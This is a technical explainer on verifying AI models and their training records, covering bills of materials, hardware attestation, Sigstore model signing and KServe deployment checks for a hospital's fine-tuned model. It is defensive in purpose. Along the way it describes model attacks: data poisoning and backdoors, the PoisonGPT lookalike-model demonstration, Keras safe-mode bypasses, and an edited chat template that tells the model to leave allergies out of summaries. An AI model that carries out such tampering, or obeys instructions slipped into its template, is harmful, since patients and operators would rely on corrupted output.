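The platform accepts only pre-approved TensorFlow jobs for classification and regression on tables and images, so the hospital couldn't train its adapter there. Vandendriessche and colleagues restricted jobs this way because a developer who could run arbitrary code on a worker might falsify the bill.

One key pair signs everything, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key, and replacing it regularly. They also suggest that a production version could let each organisation control its own signing key. That would limit the damage from a single theft, but a developer whose organisation held the key would again be vouching for itself unless the platform also signed.

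The platform also cannot detect poisoned data, meaning training examples that someone has altered or added to make the model misbehave. It checks that a dataset has the right structure, and if a poisoned dataset passes that check, the bill will contain its correct digest.

Vandendriessche and colleagues state that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to artifacts. Their security evaluation is a threat analysis that describes classes of attack, countermeasures and remaining weaknesses, but does not count attacks attempted and caught. The claim needs little further support for files altered after signing. It is much weaker for an attacker who breaks out of the container or finds a flaw in the interface, both of which the analysis lists as open risks.

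### TAIBOM: linking the components

An AIBoMGen bill covers one training run. TAIBOM, the framework of Safronov and colleagues, has a data model that extends from the datasets to the system in use. Applied to the hospital's adapter, its main objects would be these:

| Object | What it would describe |
|---|---|
| TrainingData, grouped in a DataPack | The prepared notes, with digest, source and licence |
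| TrainingCode | The fine-tuning program and its SBOM |
| TrainedSystem | The combination of that DataPack and TrainingCode |
| Weights | The adapter that the TrainedSystem produced |
| Config | The settings, and the links from the weights to their training data |
| InferencingCode | The server program and its SBOM |
| InferenceSystem | The deployed service, made up of the Config and the InferencingCode |

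Each object contains signed digests, which a verifier can follow back from the service to the adapter, then to the notes and the training program. The links also help trace the effects of vulnerabilities. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in a training library, under Safronov and colleagues' approach the hospital would search for every TrainingCode object whose SBOM lists the library, then find the weights that came from it. An SBOM of the serving image would miss those weights, because the server may never load the training library.

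A hospital that wants linked, signed records of datasets and models does not need a new kind of bill. AIBoMGen's bills are signed but otherwise ordinary CycloneDX documents that refer to a signed link containing the digests of both the dataset and the model. SPDX can also connect a model with its dataset and hold digests of their files. Safronov and colleagues claim that CycloneDX and SPDX do not establish cryptographic links between components such as datasets and weights. AIBoMGen is a counterexample for CycloneDX, but the claim is fair as a description of common practice, since neither format requires a signature or a digest, and AIBoMGen keeps the detailed evidence in a separate in-toto file.

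TAIBOM also lacks an independent witness, since the parties who supply datasets and train models sign for their own work. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that they assume dataset providers and signing authorities are trustworthy. In their comparison table, they credit TAIBOM with detecting data poisoning, but it can detect only changes made after signing.

For datasets too large to sign in full, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing digests of a sample of the data. This gives weak protection against small changes. If the sample covers a random 1% of the blocks, an attacker who alters one block has a 99% chance of going undetected, and an attacker who can see which blocks the signature covers can avoid them. Safronov and colleagues report no measurements of signing time, storage or how well the scheme detects tampering, so TAIBOM is best read as a design. They also leave to future work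 how to withdraw claims about compromised components.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

AIBoMGen restricts developers because its operator has no other way to know what code ran. Processor hardware offers an alternative called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that other software, including the operating system and the administrator's tools, cannot read or alter. Intel's SGX protects a single program in an "enclave". Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which can run existing software with little or no change.

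Remote attestation gives an outsider evidence that isolation alone does not, through a report signed with the processor's own key. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a TDX protocol for training runs that works roughly as follows.

1. The processor's security software computes a digest of the virtual machine's image as it starts.
2. The training program computes digests of the dataset, base model and settings, trains the model, and computes a digest of the result.
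3. It passes these digests to the processor, along with a challenge, a fresh value from whoever requested the run. The processor combines them with the digest of the image in an authenticated report.
4. A signing enclave from Intel checks the report and signs it. The result is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the image's digest with that of the program it expects, and checks the challenge to make sure that the quote isn't an old one. It then reads the digests of the dataset and model.

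Whether a quote supports a training claim depends on the program that ran. If the program produces a quote only after training on the data it measured, the quote is good evidence that the training happened. Someone therefore has to review the program's code and publish its digest. Otherwise, the verifier will know exactly which program ran but not what it does.

A trusted platform module (TPM) gives more limited evidence. This security component stores digests of the firmware and system software as a machine starts. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, it keeps the digests in special registers and can sign a quote of their values. It doesn't isolate a running program from the rest of the machine.

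### Atlas, Laminator and AICert compared

Several research systems use this hardware to produce evidence about training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes one from Intel researchers. PAL*M is a successor to Laminator for language models. AICert is a prototype from the company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation.

| | Atlas | Laminator | AICert | PAL*M |
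|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence connects | Inputs and outputs of each pipeline step, chained to earlier steps | Dataset, architecture, settings and trained model | Inputs and outputs of one fine-tuning run | Dataset, settings, base model and result, including for fine-tuning |
| Hardware | Intel TDX processor | Intel SGX processor | Microsoft Azure machine with a virtual TPM | Intel TDX processor and Nvidia H100 graphics processor |
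| Measured training overhead | Under 8%, in preliminary tests | 0.32% or less | None reported | About 6% or less |

Atlas has the broadest scope. Each signed record includes the digest of the record for every verified input, so a record for the hospital's adapter would lead back to the one for the prepared notes, and then to earlier steps. Atlas stores the records in a transparency log, which is public, searchable and append-only. But its hardware protection does not cover graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training a language model. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge the gap and expect newer graphics processors to fill it.

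Laminator can also attest to statistics about a dataset. For example, the hospital could prove what proportion of its notes came from women without showing anyone the notes. Attesting to such statistics added 0.36% to 2.05% to the running time. Laminator's roots of trust are the chip maker and outside certifiers, who vouch for anything a computer cannot calculate, such as whether the notes came from real consultations.

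The overhead figures are not directly comparable. Duddu and colleagues measured Laminator against the same training running in an enclave, so their 0.32% excludes the overhead of the enclave itself. They also used only ordinary processors. One text classifier with about two million parameters took 59 hours to train, and the hospital's base model is about 3,500 times larger. Spoczynski and colleagues do not give a baseline for their 8%, but they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning Llama 2 inside SGX or TDX added less than 10% overhead. That suggests how much to add to figures like Laminator's to account for the enclave.

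PAL*M comes closest to the hospital's case. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instruction-and-response pairs by training a small adapter. The run took about four and a half hours, and PAL*M added roughly half a minute when the dataset fitted in protected memory. As with Laminator, the added time was measured against a machine that already had hardware protection switched on.

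Larger datasets stay on disk, and training programs read their records in random order. This causes a problem for digests. If PAL*M computed one digest of the file at the start, an attacker who controlled the disk could alter a record before the program read it. If it computed a running digest of the records in the order of reading, the result would differ from run to run. PAL*M instead uses a multiset hash:

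MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here b is a record together with its position in the dataset, h(b) is a large number derived from b, and M_b is the number of times the program read b. PAL*M multiplies the h(b) values together in a finite field, a number system in which results stay within a fixed size. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, an honest run gives the same result in whatever order it reads the records, but a changed or misplaced record alters the result.

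Each record takes about 2.4 milliseconds. That hardly matters in fine-tuning, where the Llama model needed about 311 milliseconds of computing per record, but it adds substantially to the running time when the main work is light. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that overhead made up 38% of the total time for preparing a dataset and 43% for calculating its statistics. These jobs therefore took 60% and 74% longer than they would have without PAL*M. A publisher would incur this overhead once per dataset rather than once per model.

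AICert also works with graphics processors, but its evidence covers only fine-tuning on Azure. No outside party had audited it as of Aguirre and Millet's 2024 account. The software checks the system's measurements automatically, but a user has to compare the digests of the inputs and outputs by hand. Some of the input digests use SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a dataset's author could prepare a harmless version to show and a harmful one with the same digest to use.

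According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert can certify only that specific code ran on some data, and users have to check the content of both themselves. Aguirre and Millet therefore overstate what it does when they write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

### Trusting a platform operator or a chip maker

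Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided hardware protection because of its cost, its dependence on particular suppliers and its history of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Some of their other objections are less convincing. They call Laminator's output format proprietary, but it follows the structure of Hugging Face's model-card metadata. They also say that Atlas lacks support for easy integration into existing pipelines, but its prototype connects to Kubeflow, a widely used tool for running them.

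Attacks are a serious concern. Duddu and colleagues concede that a leaked signing key would undermine the evidence, and they cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted such keys from SGX. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to confirm that their protocol resists forgery and replay, but the proof assumes that the hardware works as Intel and Nvidia describe. They exclude side channels and physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory bus. That exclusion is reasonable in many uses of this hardware, because the attacker is somewhere else. But the party with a motive to cheat on a claim about training may own the machine and have months of unsupervised access to it. A publisher's quote is therefore more convincing if the machine belongs to a cloud company with no interest in the result.

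In AICert, the cloud provider supplies the virtual TPM, and Mithril Security lists the provider among the parties that users must trust. Someone who accepts an AICert certificate relies on both the cloud provider and Mithril Security's software, even though Aguirre and Millet present secure hardware as a way to avoid relying on a trusted third party.

Privacy may decide the choice for the hospital, because its adapter learns from patients' notes and a platform like AIBoMGen would receive those notes in full. With TDX and a compatible graphics processor, the hospital could rent a machine whose operator cannot read the notes, and other hospitals could check the quote without seeing them. If nobody outside the hospital relies on the claim, it should be enough for a training server to sign in-toto links with a key the data team cannot use.

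The hospital cannot arrange any of this for the base model, because its training is over. It can ask the publisher for records that an independent platform or protected hardware signed during training. If there are none, the publisher could sign its claim about the training data now, but the signature would only show who makes the claim. The hospital should then record the claim in the bill as the publisher's unverified statement.

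## Verifying model files with hashes and signatures

The hospital can't repeat its base model's training, but it can check whether the 14 GB on its disk match the bytes the publisher released. For that it needs the right digests and a good reason to believe they came from the publisher.

### Why one digest is not enough

Makers of operating systems have long published one signed digest for each installation image. A model publisher could do the same by packing all its files into one archive. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why this suits models badly. If the publisher corrects one line in a configuration file, it has to hash and sign the whole archive again. A user who needs only the weights has to download everything before checking anything. (Red Hat also argues that checking a single digest means loading the whole model into memory. It doesn't,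 because a hash function can read a file a little at a time.)

Signing each file separately avoids those drawbacks but lets people mix files from different releases. Suppose the publisher released two versions of the base model, each with its own tokenizer, and signed every file. An attacker or a faulty copying script could pair the old tokenizer with the new weights. Every signature would still verify, but the model would receive the wrong numbers for many words.

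The usual approach is to sign a manifest of all the files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this. A program can compute the file digests in parallel and split very large files into sections, each with its own digest. One signature covers the whole set, so a file from another release does not match the manifest.

### The format from the inside out

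In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for signed manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a "detached" signature, a separate file that the publisher distributes with the model without changing the model's own files. This file, often named model.sig, has four layers.

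The innermost layer is the manifest, with the path and digest of each file. From these digests a program can compute a root digest, which identifies the whole model in one value. In its simplest form:

R = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the file digests in a fixed order, ‖ joins them end to end, and H is the hash function. If any file changes, the root digest R changes too. R does not cover the files' names, so a verifier should still compare the full list.

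The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, a general-purpose record from the same project as the layouts and links that a publisher can use for training steps. For the hospital's base model it might look like this, with shortened digests and type name:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "base-7b", "digest": {"sha256": "4d7e..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
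    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "ignore_paths": ["chat_template.jinja"]
    },
    "resources": [
      {"name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "a81c..."},
      {"name": "part-1.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "c09a..."},
      {"name": "part-2.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "5be2..."},
      {"name": "part-3.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "f713..."},
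      {"name": "tokenizer.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "09d6..."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The subject is what the statement is about, identified by its root digest. The predicate is what the signer states about the subject, here the list of files and the method for computing their digests. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the reference tool, instead describes each file as a separate subject, so anyone writing a parser should work from a real signature file.

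Next comes the envelope, in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement and the signature together. The signature covers the statement and a label for its type, joined like this:

"DSSEv1" ‖ length of type ‖ type ‖ length of statement ‖ statement

The signature covers the label, so an attacker cannot present the same signed bytes as a different kind of document. The lengths fix where the label ends and the statement begins.

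The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore is an open-source project that provides signing tools and public services. The bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. It has the same structure for every signing method, including methods that don't use Sigstore's services.

A bundle is enough to check that a signature is mathematically valid, but not to determine whose signature the hospital should accept. An attacker who replaces the model can also replace model.sig with one that contains the attacker's own certificate. For this reason, the reference tool has default settings for signing but none for verification. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation states that there are "no sensible defaults" for verification.

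### Signing with a key, a certificate or a login

With a plain key pair, the publisher signs with the private key and the hospital supplies the public one. These are the commands in version 1.1.1 of the tool:

```
model_signing sign key base-7b --private_key key.priv --signature model.sig

model_signing verify key base-7b --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub
```

The hospital has to get key.pub by a route that an attacker doesn't control. This is easy for the adapter, because the same organisation signs and verifies it, but harder for a model from a stranger. The tool can also sign with a key stored in a hardware device.

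With a certificate, the hospital supplies the certificate authority it trusts instead of the publisher's key:

```
model_signing verify certificate base-7b --signature model.sig \
  --certificate_chain root.pem
```

The publisher can then change its key without sending a new one to every user. But this command specifies an authority rather than a signer, so other organisations' signatures may also pass if the authority issues them signing certificates. The safest authority is therefore one that certifies only the publisher's release keys.

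The third method, "keyless" signing, does use a key, but nobody has to keep it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the announcement of the tool's first stable version, recommends it for every training pipeline. It works like this:

1. The signer logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a short-lived token. An automated job can use the identity of its own workflow instead of a person's.
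2. The tool creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the login identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign a model.
4. The tool signs the envelope and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signing event and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
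6. The tool puts the certificate, the log entry and the proof in the bundle.

The hospital verifies the result by giving the identity and the provider that it expects:

```
model_signing verify base-7b --signature model.sig \
  --identity "$EXPECTED_IDENTITY" \
  --identity_provider "$EXPECTED_PROVIDER"
```

By then the certificate has expired, but the time in the log shows that the publisher signed while it was valid. With all three methods, the tool then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list.

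Publishers can use the log to discover misuse. If someone signs a model with a publisher's stolen login, the log publicly records the signature under the publisher's identity. The log doesn't block the signature, though, and the publisher will notice only if it monitors the log. The log also doesn't ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google claimed it did when announcing the tool. An insider could sign two different models under one identity and send them to different users. Both models would pass verification, and anyone who checked the log could find both signatures.

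If a member of the hospital's data team signs the adapter with a personal login, that person's identity stays in the public log permanently. To avoid this, the hospital could run a private Sigstore instance, which the tool supports, or sign the adapter with a plain key.

### Four changes to the hospital's files

Suppose the publisher of the base model signs without a long-term key, and the hospital has stored the expected identity and provider in its own configuration. The publisher has left one file, chat_template.jinja, out of the manifest because it often corrects this file after a release. The template arranges the text of each request before it reaches the model.

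| Change | Result with default settings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One byte differs in part-2.safetensors | Fails | The digest does not match the signed one |
| Someone adds custom_loader.py to the folder | Fails | The manifest does not list the file |
| Someone edits chat_template.jinja | Succeeds | The publisher excluded the file |
| An attacker replaces the model and signs it with another login | Fails | The identity does not match |

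In the first case, the message may mislead staff. When Red Hat deleted a configuration file from a signed model as a demonstration, the tool reported "Signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and only the files had changed. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the error has included details of the cause since version 1.1.0. The demonstration also shows that the tool treats a missing file as a failure. CoSAI presents separate digests as a way to check only the files a user needs, but with this tool the hospital has to download every file on the list.

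The added file makes verification fail only if nobody has relaxed the check. Version 1.1.0 introduced an option, "ignore unsigned files", that accepts anything extra in the folder. This is useful because hubs and copying tools often leave extra files behind. But some programs run Python files stored beside the weights, so the added file could matter more than any of the signed ones. sampras343's *Model Transparency Go*, a version of the tool in another programming language, includes the option in its example of certificate verification, where readers may copy it without noticing. It is safer to ignore only specific paths, as IBM tells users of its Granite models to do for two paths that belong to the version-control system Git. The hospital could also copy only the listed files into an empty folder and load the model from there.

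The edited template is the most dangerous of the four because the tool still reports success. An attacker could add an instruction to leave allergies out of every summary. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the signer excluded, and the verifier skips them automatically. The hospital should read that list before it accepts a signature. It might allow only documentation and Git files to be excluded, or keep its own digest of the template.

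In the last case the attacker's signature is valid. The certificate is genuine, the log contains the entry and every file matches the manifest. Only a comparison with the expected identity exposes the substitution, so the hospital has to pin that identity by choosing it in advance and storing it where the attacker can't change it. A script that reads the expected identity from the bundle, or from a README file in the model's folder, would accept the attacker's identity.

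The hospital has to pin the provider too, because an email address in a certificate is only as reliable as the provider's check that the person owns it, and two providers may check differently. The example commands in Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* specify both the signer's identity and the provider. In *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, hsiangjenli signed a model through GitHub and found that verification failed when the command named Google instead.

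The hospital should test its verifier with bad files as well as good ones. In version 1.0 of the tool, a bug made the command-line program print a success message and return a success code even when verification failed. A script that relied on the return code would have started models that failed verification. A test with one altered file would have found the bug, which version 1.0.1 fixed.

### Binding the bill to the model

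A signed AIBOM and a signed model can each be genuine and still have nothing to do with each other. Someone might attach last year's bill to this year's weights, for example. The publisher can rule this out by putting the bill inside a signed statement whose subject is the model's root digest:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "base-7b", "digest": {"sha256": "4d7e..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "cyclonedx",
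  "predicate": {
    "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
    "specVersion": "1.7",
    "components": []
  }
}
```

The real predicate would contain the whole bill. Sigstore's general signing tool, Cosign, supports both SPDX and CycloneDX bills in statements of this kind.

The hospital first verifies the model's signature and takes the root digest from it. It then verifies the signature on the bill's statement and checks that the statement's subject has the same digest. Finally, it compares the file digests in the bill with those in the manifest, because the author could have attached the right subject to a bill with the wrong contents.

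The bill's author and the model's publisher must compute the root digest in the same way. The copy of the tool in securesign's *Model Transparency* has a "digest" command that prints the root digest, using the same exclusion rules as signing. If the bill's author excludes a file that the publisher included, the digests will differ even though the model is identical. The bill should therefore record the method and the exclusions alongside the digest.

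Publishers and users may also want to attach other claims to a model, such as its provenance, a security team's scan results or a quality team's test results. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework includes a statement format for provenance, which covers how someone built an artifact and from what. Designers of the OMS format disagree about where these claims should go. CoSAI suggests that a publisher could add a model card as a new field in the model's signed statement. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, issue 586 of the tool's public repository, ralphbean proposes keeping the model signature, provenance and bill of materials as separate signed statements, and argues that the model signature should not cover the files that hold the other two.

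The second design is better for claims that arrive later. If the model signature covered a file of attestations, adding a scan result a month after release would invalidate the signature, and only the publisher could sign again. With separate statements, each party signs what it knows. A companion proposal, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* (ralphbean), gives every statement the model's root digest as its subject and suggests collecting the statements in one file, one per line.

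For the hospital, the combination could look like this:

| Statement | Subject | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Base model | The publisher |
| Provenance | Adapter | The training server |
| Bill of materials | Base model, adapter and serving image | The hospital's build system |
| Test result | Base model and adapter together | The quality team |

Separate statements are also easy to delete. ralphbean answers that users can require particular statements from particular signers, so the hospital would refuse a model without a test result from its quality team. This works only for favourable results. If the team signs a failed test and an attacker removes it, nothing in the remaining files shows that it existed. The hospital should require a recent passing result and keep records of failed tests in a system that the people who deploy models can't edit.

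With default settings, the signing tool treats any unlisted file in the model's folder as a failure, including a newly added file of attestations. The hospital can avoid this by storing the attestations elsewhere or excluding that one file by name. If the hospital packages the model as a container image, ralphbean recommends attaching each attestation to the image as a separate object, which leaves the image's digest unchanged.

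### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that signed models have a badge on their pages. Users verify the models with a certificate from NVIDIA. Under the published instructions, they download the certificate from the same NGC service as the models, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace both. The hospital should get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy.

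Users don't necessarily check the signature on a signed model. NVIDIA distributes many models with NIM, its packaged software for running them. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but users have to verify the signature by hand. That takes several steps, including finding the model's version tag inside the container and downloading the model and its signature separately. Some users will do this, but probably not most. Older instructions, in NVIDIA's first announcement and the introduction by Maruseac and colleagues, add a small obstacle by leaving the word "certificate" out of the verification command. Without it, the tool defaults to keyless signing.

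IBM signs its Granite models with keyless signatures, using an IBM identity and IBM's own login provider, but it still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:37283* (2026) announced the general release of a supported signing tool on 9 July 2026. The tool works with a private Sigstore instance, which suits organisations that don't want their signing events in a public log.

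The big public hubs have been slow to adopt model signing. Sigstore's launch announcement named Kaggle and Hugging Face as hubs that could verify signatures on upload or sign models that arrive unsigned. According to ralphbean's companion proposal, Hugging Face has no feature for signing the files it receives, although publishers can upload their own signature files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) found no documented security measures on Kaggle beyond isolated notebooks and standard file formats.

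None of these announcements gives the number of signed models. Digregorio and colleagues counted more than 2.1 million models on Hugging Face alone, and probably only a very small share of them are signed.

The hospital's base model may well have no signature. If so, the hospital can download an exact revision, compare the digests with any that the publisher has posted elsewhere, and sign its own manifest. Later checks would show whether the files have changed since the hospital accepted them, but not whether the first download was genuine. The bill should identify the signature as the hospital's.

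### What a valid signature leaves open

Google says users can trust a signed model if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, but this overstates the guarantee because the training data could still be poisoned. CoSAI is more careful and notes that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training finishes and again at publication, to expose any tampering in between. The hospital can then compare the two manifests and, if they differ, ask the publisher why.

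PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security, shows why users need to check the signer's identity. The company edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the model's publisher, EleutherAI. Google (2023) argued that signatures would make such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. It would fail verification only for users who had pinned EleutherAI's identity as the signer. A user who accepted any valid signature would have loaded the altered model, and the signature would only have helped trace the attacker afterwards.

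### Files that run code when loaded

A signature check compares bytes without opening the model. The server may then be at risk when it loads the file, because files in some formats can run code. The best-known such format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine.

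| Format | Contents | Can loading run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, as in many older PyTorch files | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, plus weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive | A JSON description of the model, plus weights | The loader tries to prevent it |
| Skops, for scikit-learn models | A JSON description of Python objects | The loader tries to prevent it |
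| ONNX | A graph built from a limited set of operations | Unlikely |
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers with a short description | The format has no place for code |

Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and Skops, the two formats whose loaders are meant to make a complete model safe. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which let a model file run commands of the attacker's choice.

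One attack on Keras shows that a text format is not safe in itself. A Keras archive describes each layer of the model in JSON, including the name of the Python function that creates it. Digregorio and colleagues put the name of a standard function that runs system commands there instead, and Keras called it while building the layer. After Keras restricted the permitted functions to trusted modules, they got around the restriction with a function inside Keras that turns off its safe mode. A third attack worked because Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without a warning, when a user loaded an older HDF5 file.

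The developers have fixed all six flaws, including the last of the Keras flaws in version 3.11.3. But Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary, and said that "models are code". That seems right for any format that can describe arbitrary Python objects, but it is too strong for safetensors, which can hold only numbers and labels, although a model in that format may come with separate Python code for its architecture.

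Scanners on the hubs catch some of these files. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks to Hugging Face, with permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled several of them "Unsafe", but it labelled two Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer, a feature that can hold custom code. Such mistakes make counts of flagged models hard to interpret. As of April 2025, the scanning company Protect AI had flagged issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but that total includes "suspicious" files as well as unsafe ones. The researchers cite an earlier three-month monitoring study that identified 91 malicious models.

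Labels such as "safe mode" also affect how careful people are. In a survey of 53 practitioners by the same team, 44 worried about hidden code when a script loaded a Keras model with safe mode off, and only 8 did when it was on. At the time, safe mode did not stop the attacks. The drop is large, but the sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

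Signatures do reduce this risk. If the hospital verifies the file before any program opens it, only the publisher, or someone who can sign as the publisher, can deliver an attack through the loader. The hospital should also refuse pickle files. CoSAI gives this as an example of a rule separate from the signature. The hospital's base model already uses safetensors, so it would not need to change to comply.

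### Harmful files that passed a check

Attackers have also passed harmful files through systems that were working as designed. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company's build system was compiling a network-management product, and the company then signed the result. The attackers did not need the signing key, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys.

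In December 2024, attackers slipped code into the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular library for computer-vision models. The project's own workflow then published two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. Their provenance was valid and accurate, since that workflow had built the files. Within days, attackers used a stolen access token to publish two more malicious releases, which had no provenance. A rule requiring provenance would have blocked only the second pair. Comparing the first pair with the public source code would have revealed the miner, which was not in the repository. Waiting a week before installing new releases would also have protected users, since other people found the problem quickly. Of these two defences, only waiting also works for model weights, because they have no source code to compare them with.

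In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's pickle scanner had not flagged. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and damaged the end of the pickle data, so the scanner failed to read them. Python still ran the harmful instructions because they came before the damage. A ban on pickle files would have stopped both models.

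A trusted model name can come to point to someone else's files without any intrusion. In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name and upload new models under it. Software that still referred to "publisher/model" would then download the new account holder's files. The researchers used this to run their own code on Google and Microsoft cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. A pinned digest would have caught the switch, as would a pinned signing identity that did not depend on the Hugging Face account.

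## Where to check the files, and what the check costs

The hospital can verify its base model with a signed manifest and a pinned signer, but it still has to decide where to run the check. The four possible places differ mainly in whether the checking program reads the same bytes that the server will use.

| Checkpoint | What a checker can read there | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hub, on upload | The publisher's files | Someone changes the hospital's copy |
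| Admission control | The pod's specification | The pod later downloads different files |
| The download | Every byte that arrives | Someone changes the files on the pod's disk |
| Loading into the graphics processor (GPU) | The weights that the model computes with | Someone changes a file that never reaches the GPU, such as the tokenizer |

There may be no model bytes to read at admission. An admission rule may still be able to protect the model, depending on how the files reach the server.

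### Four delivery paths

Kliukovkin compares four ways to deliver a model in KServe. Three package the model as an OCI image, the standard container image format. The fourth leaves it as ordinary files in object storage or on a hub.

| Path | Address begins with | What fetches the files | Does the machine keep a copy for the next pod? | Can an admission rule fix the exact bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
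| Modelcar | oci:// | The container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume | oci+native:// | Kubernetes, through the container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image fetched by KServe | oci+fetch:// | KServe's init container | No | No |
| Object storage or hub | s3://, gs://, hf:// | KServe's init container | No | No |

The container runtime is the program on each machine that downloads and runs images. With a modelcar, it runs the model's image as an extra container beside the server, and the server reads the model files from that container. With an image volume, Kubernetes mounts the image's files in the server's own container as a read-only folder, so it needs no extra container. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), image volumes first appeared as an experimental feature in version 1.31 and became stable in 1.36. Many clusters will therefore not have them yet. Kliukovkin wrote the "oci+fetch"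 path for those clusters, and KServe's maintainers were still reviewing it in July 2026.

Admission control works for modelcars and image volumes because the pod's specification contains an image reference, which can include a digest. The admission rule can require a digest that the hospital's build system has signed, and the runtime later rejects any downloaded image that doesn't match it. A movable tag such as "latest" would not give this protection.

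For a model in object storage, the specification contains only an address. Even if an admission rule checked the signature of the files at that address, an attacker who controls the storage could replace them before the pod downloads them. The same problem affects "oci+fetch", although the model is an OCI image, because KServe's own code fetches the image after admission and the reference is not in a field that image verifiers read.

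Kliukovkin concludes from this that the check belongs at admission if an admission verifier can tie the reference to the bytes that will arrive, and otherwise in the component that handles the bytes. In KServe, that component is the init container. Kliukovkin has proposed adding digest and signature checks there, with one mode that blocks a model that fails them and another that only warns.

The rule is sound, but an existing admission policy may not cover image volumes. Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller, two widely used verifiers, need custom configuration to find image volume references. A hospital that already requires signed images could switch to image volumes and still admit unsigned models. It can test for this by trying to deploy an unsigned model.

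Packaging also changes the signature that the admission rule depends on, from the publisher's to the hospital's. The publisher signed a list of files, but the hospital's image has its own digest. The build system therefore has to verify the publisher's signature before it packages the model, and then sign the image.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that verifies models stored outside container images. It adds a verification step to pods with a particular label, and checks a model on a mounted disk or in a storage bucket that the cluster mounts as a file system. Kliukovkin objects that the tool has no connection to KServe's own download and cannot pin a digest. With a mounted bucket, the verifier also reads the files over the network before the server reads them again, so whoever controls the bucket can send different bytes the second time unless the machine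 kept the first copy.

### Hashing during the download

An init container can compute digests in two ways. It can save the whole model and then read it back, or it can hash each piece of a file just before writing it to disk. The second way, called streaming, takes only a few more lines than an ordinary download:

```python
def download(source, path, expected):
    digest = hashlib.sha256()
    with open(path, "wb") as output:
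        while chunk := source.read(8 * 1024 * 1024):
            digest.update(chunk)
            output.write(chunk)
    if digest.hexdigest() != expected:
        os.remove(path)
        raise SystemExit(1)
```

The expected digest comes from the verified manifest. The function writes unverified bytes to disk, but the server can't open them before the check passes, because Kubernetes starts the server only after the init container succeeds. Hashing the file as it streams requires the bytes in order, so a download tool that fetches several parts at once needs a digest for each part or a separate hashing pass at the end.

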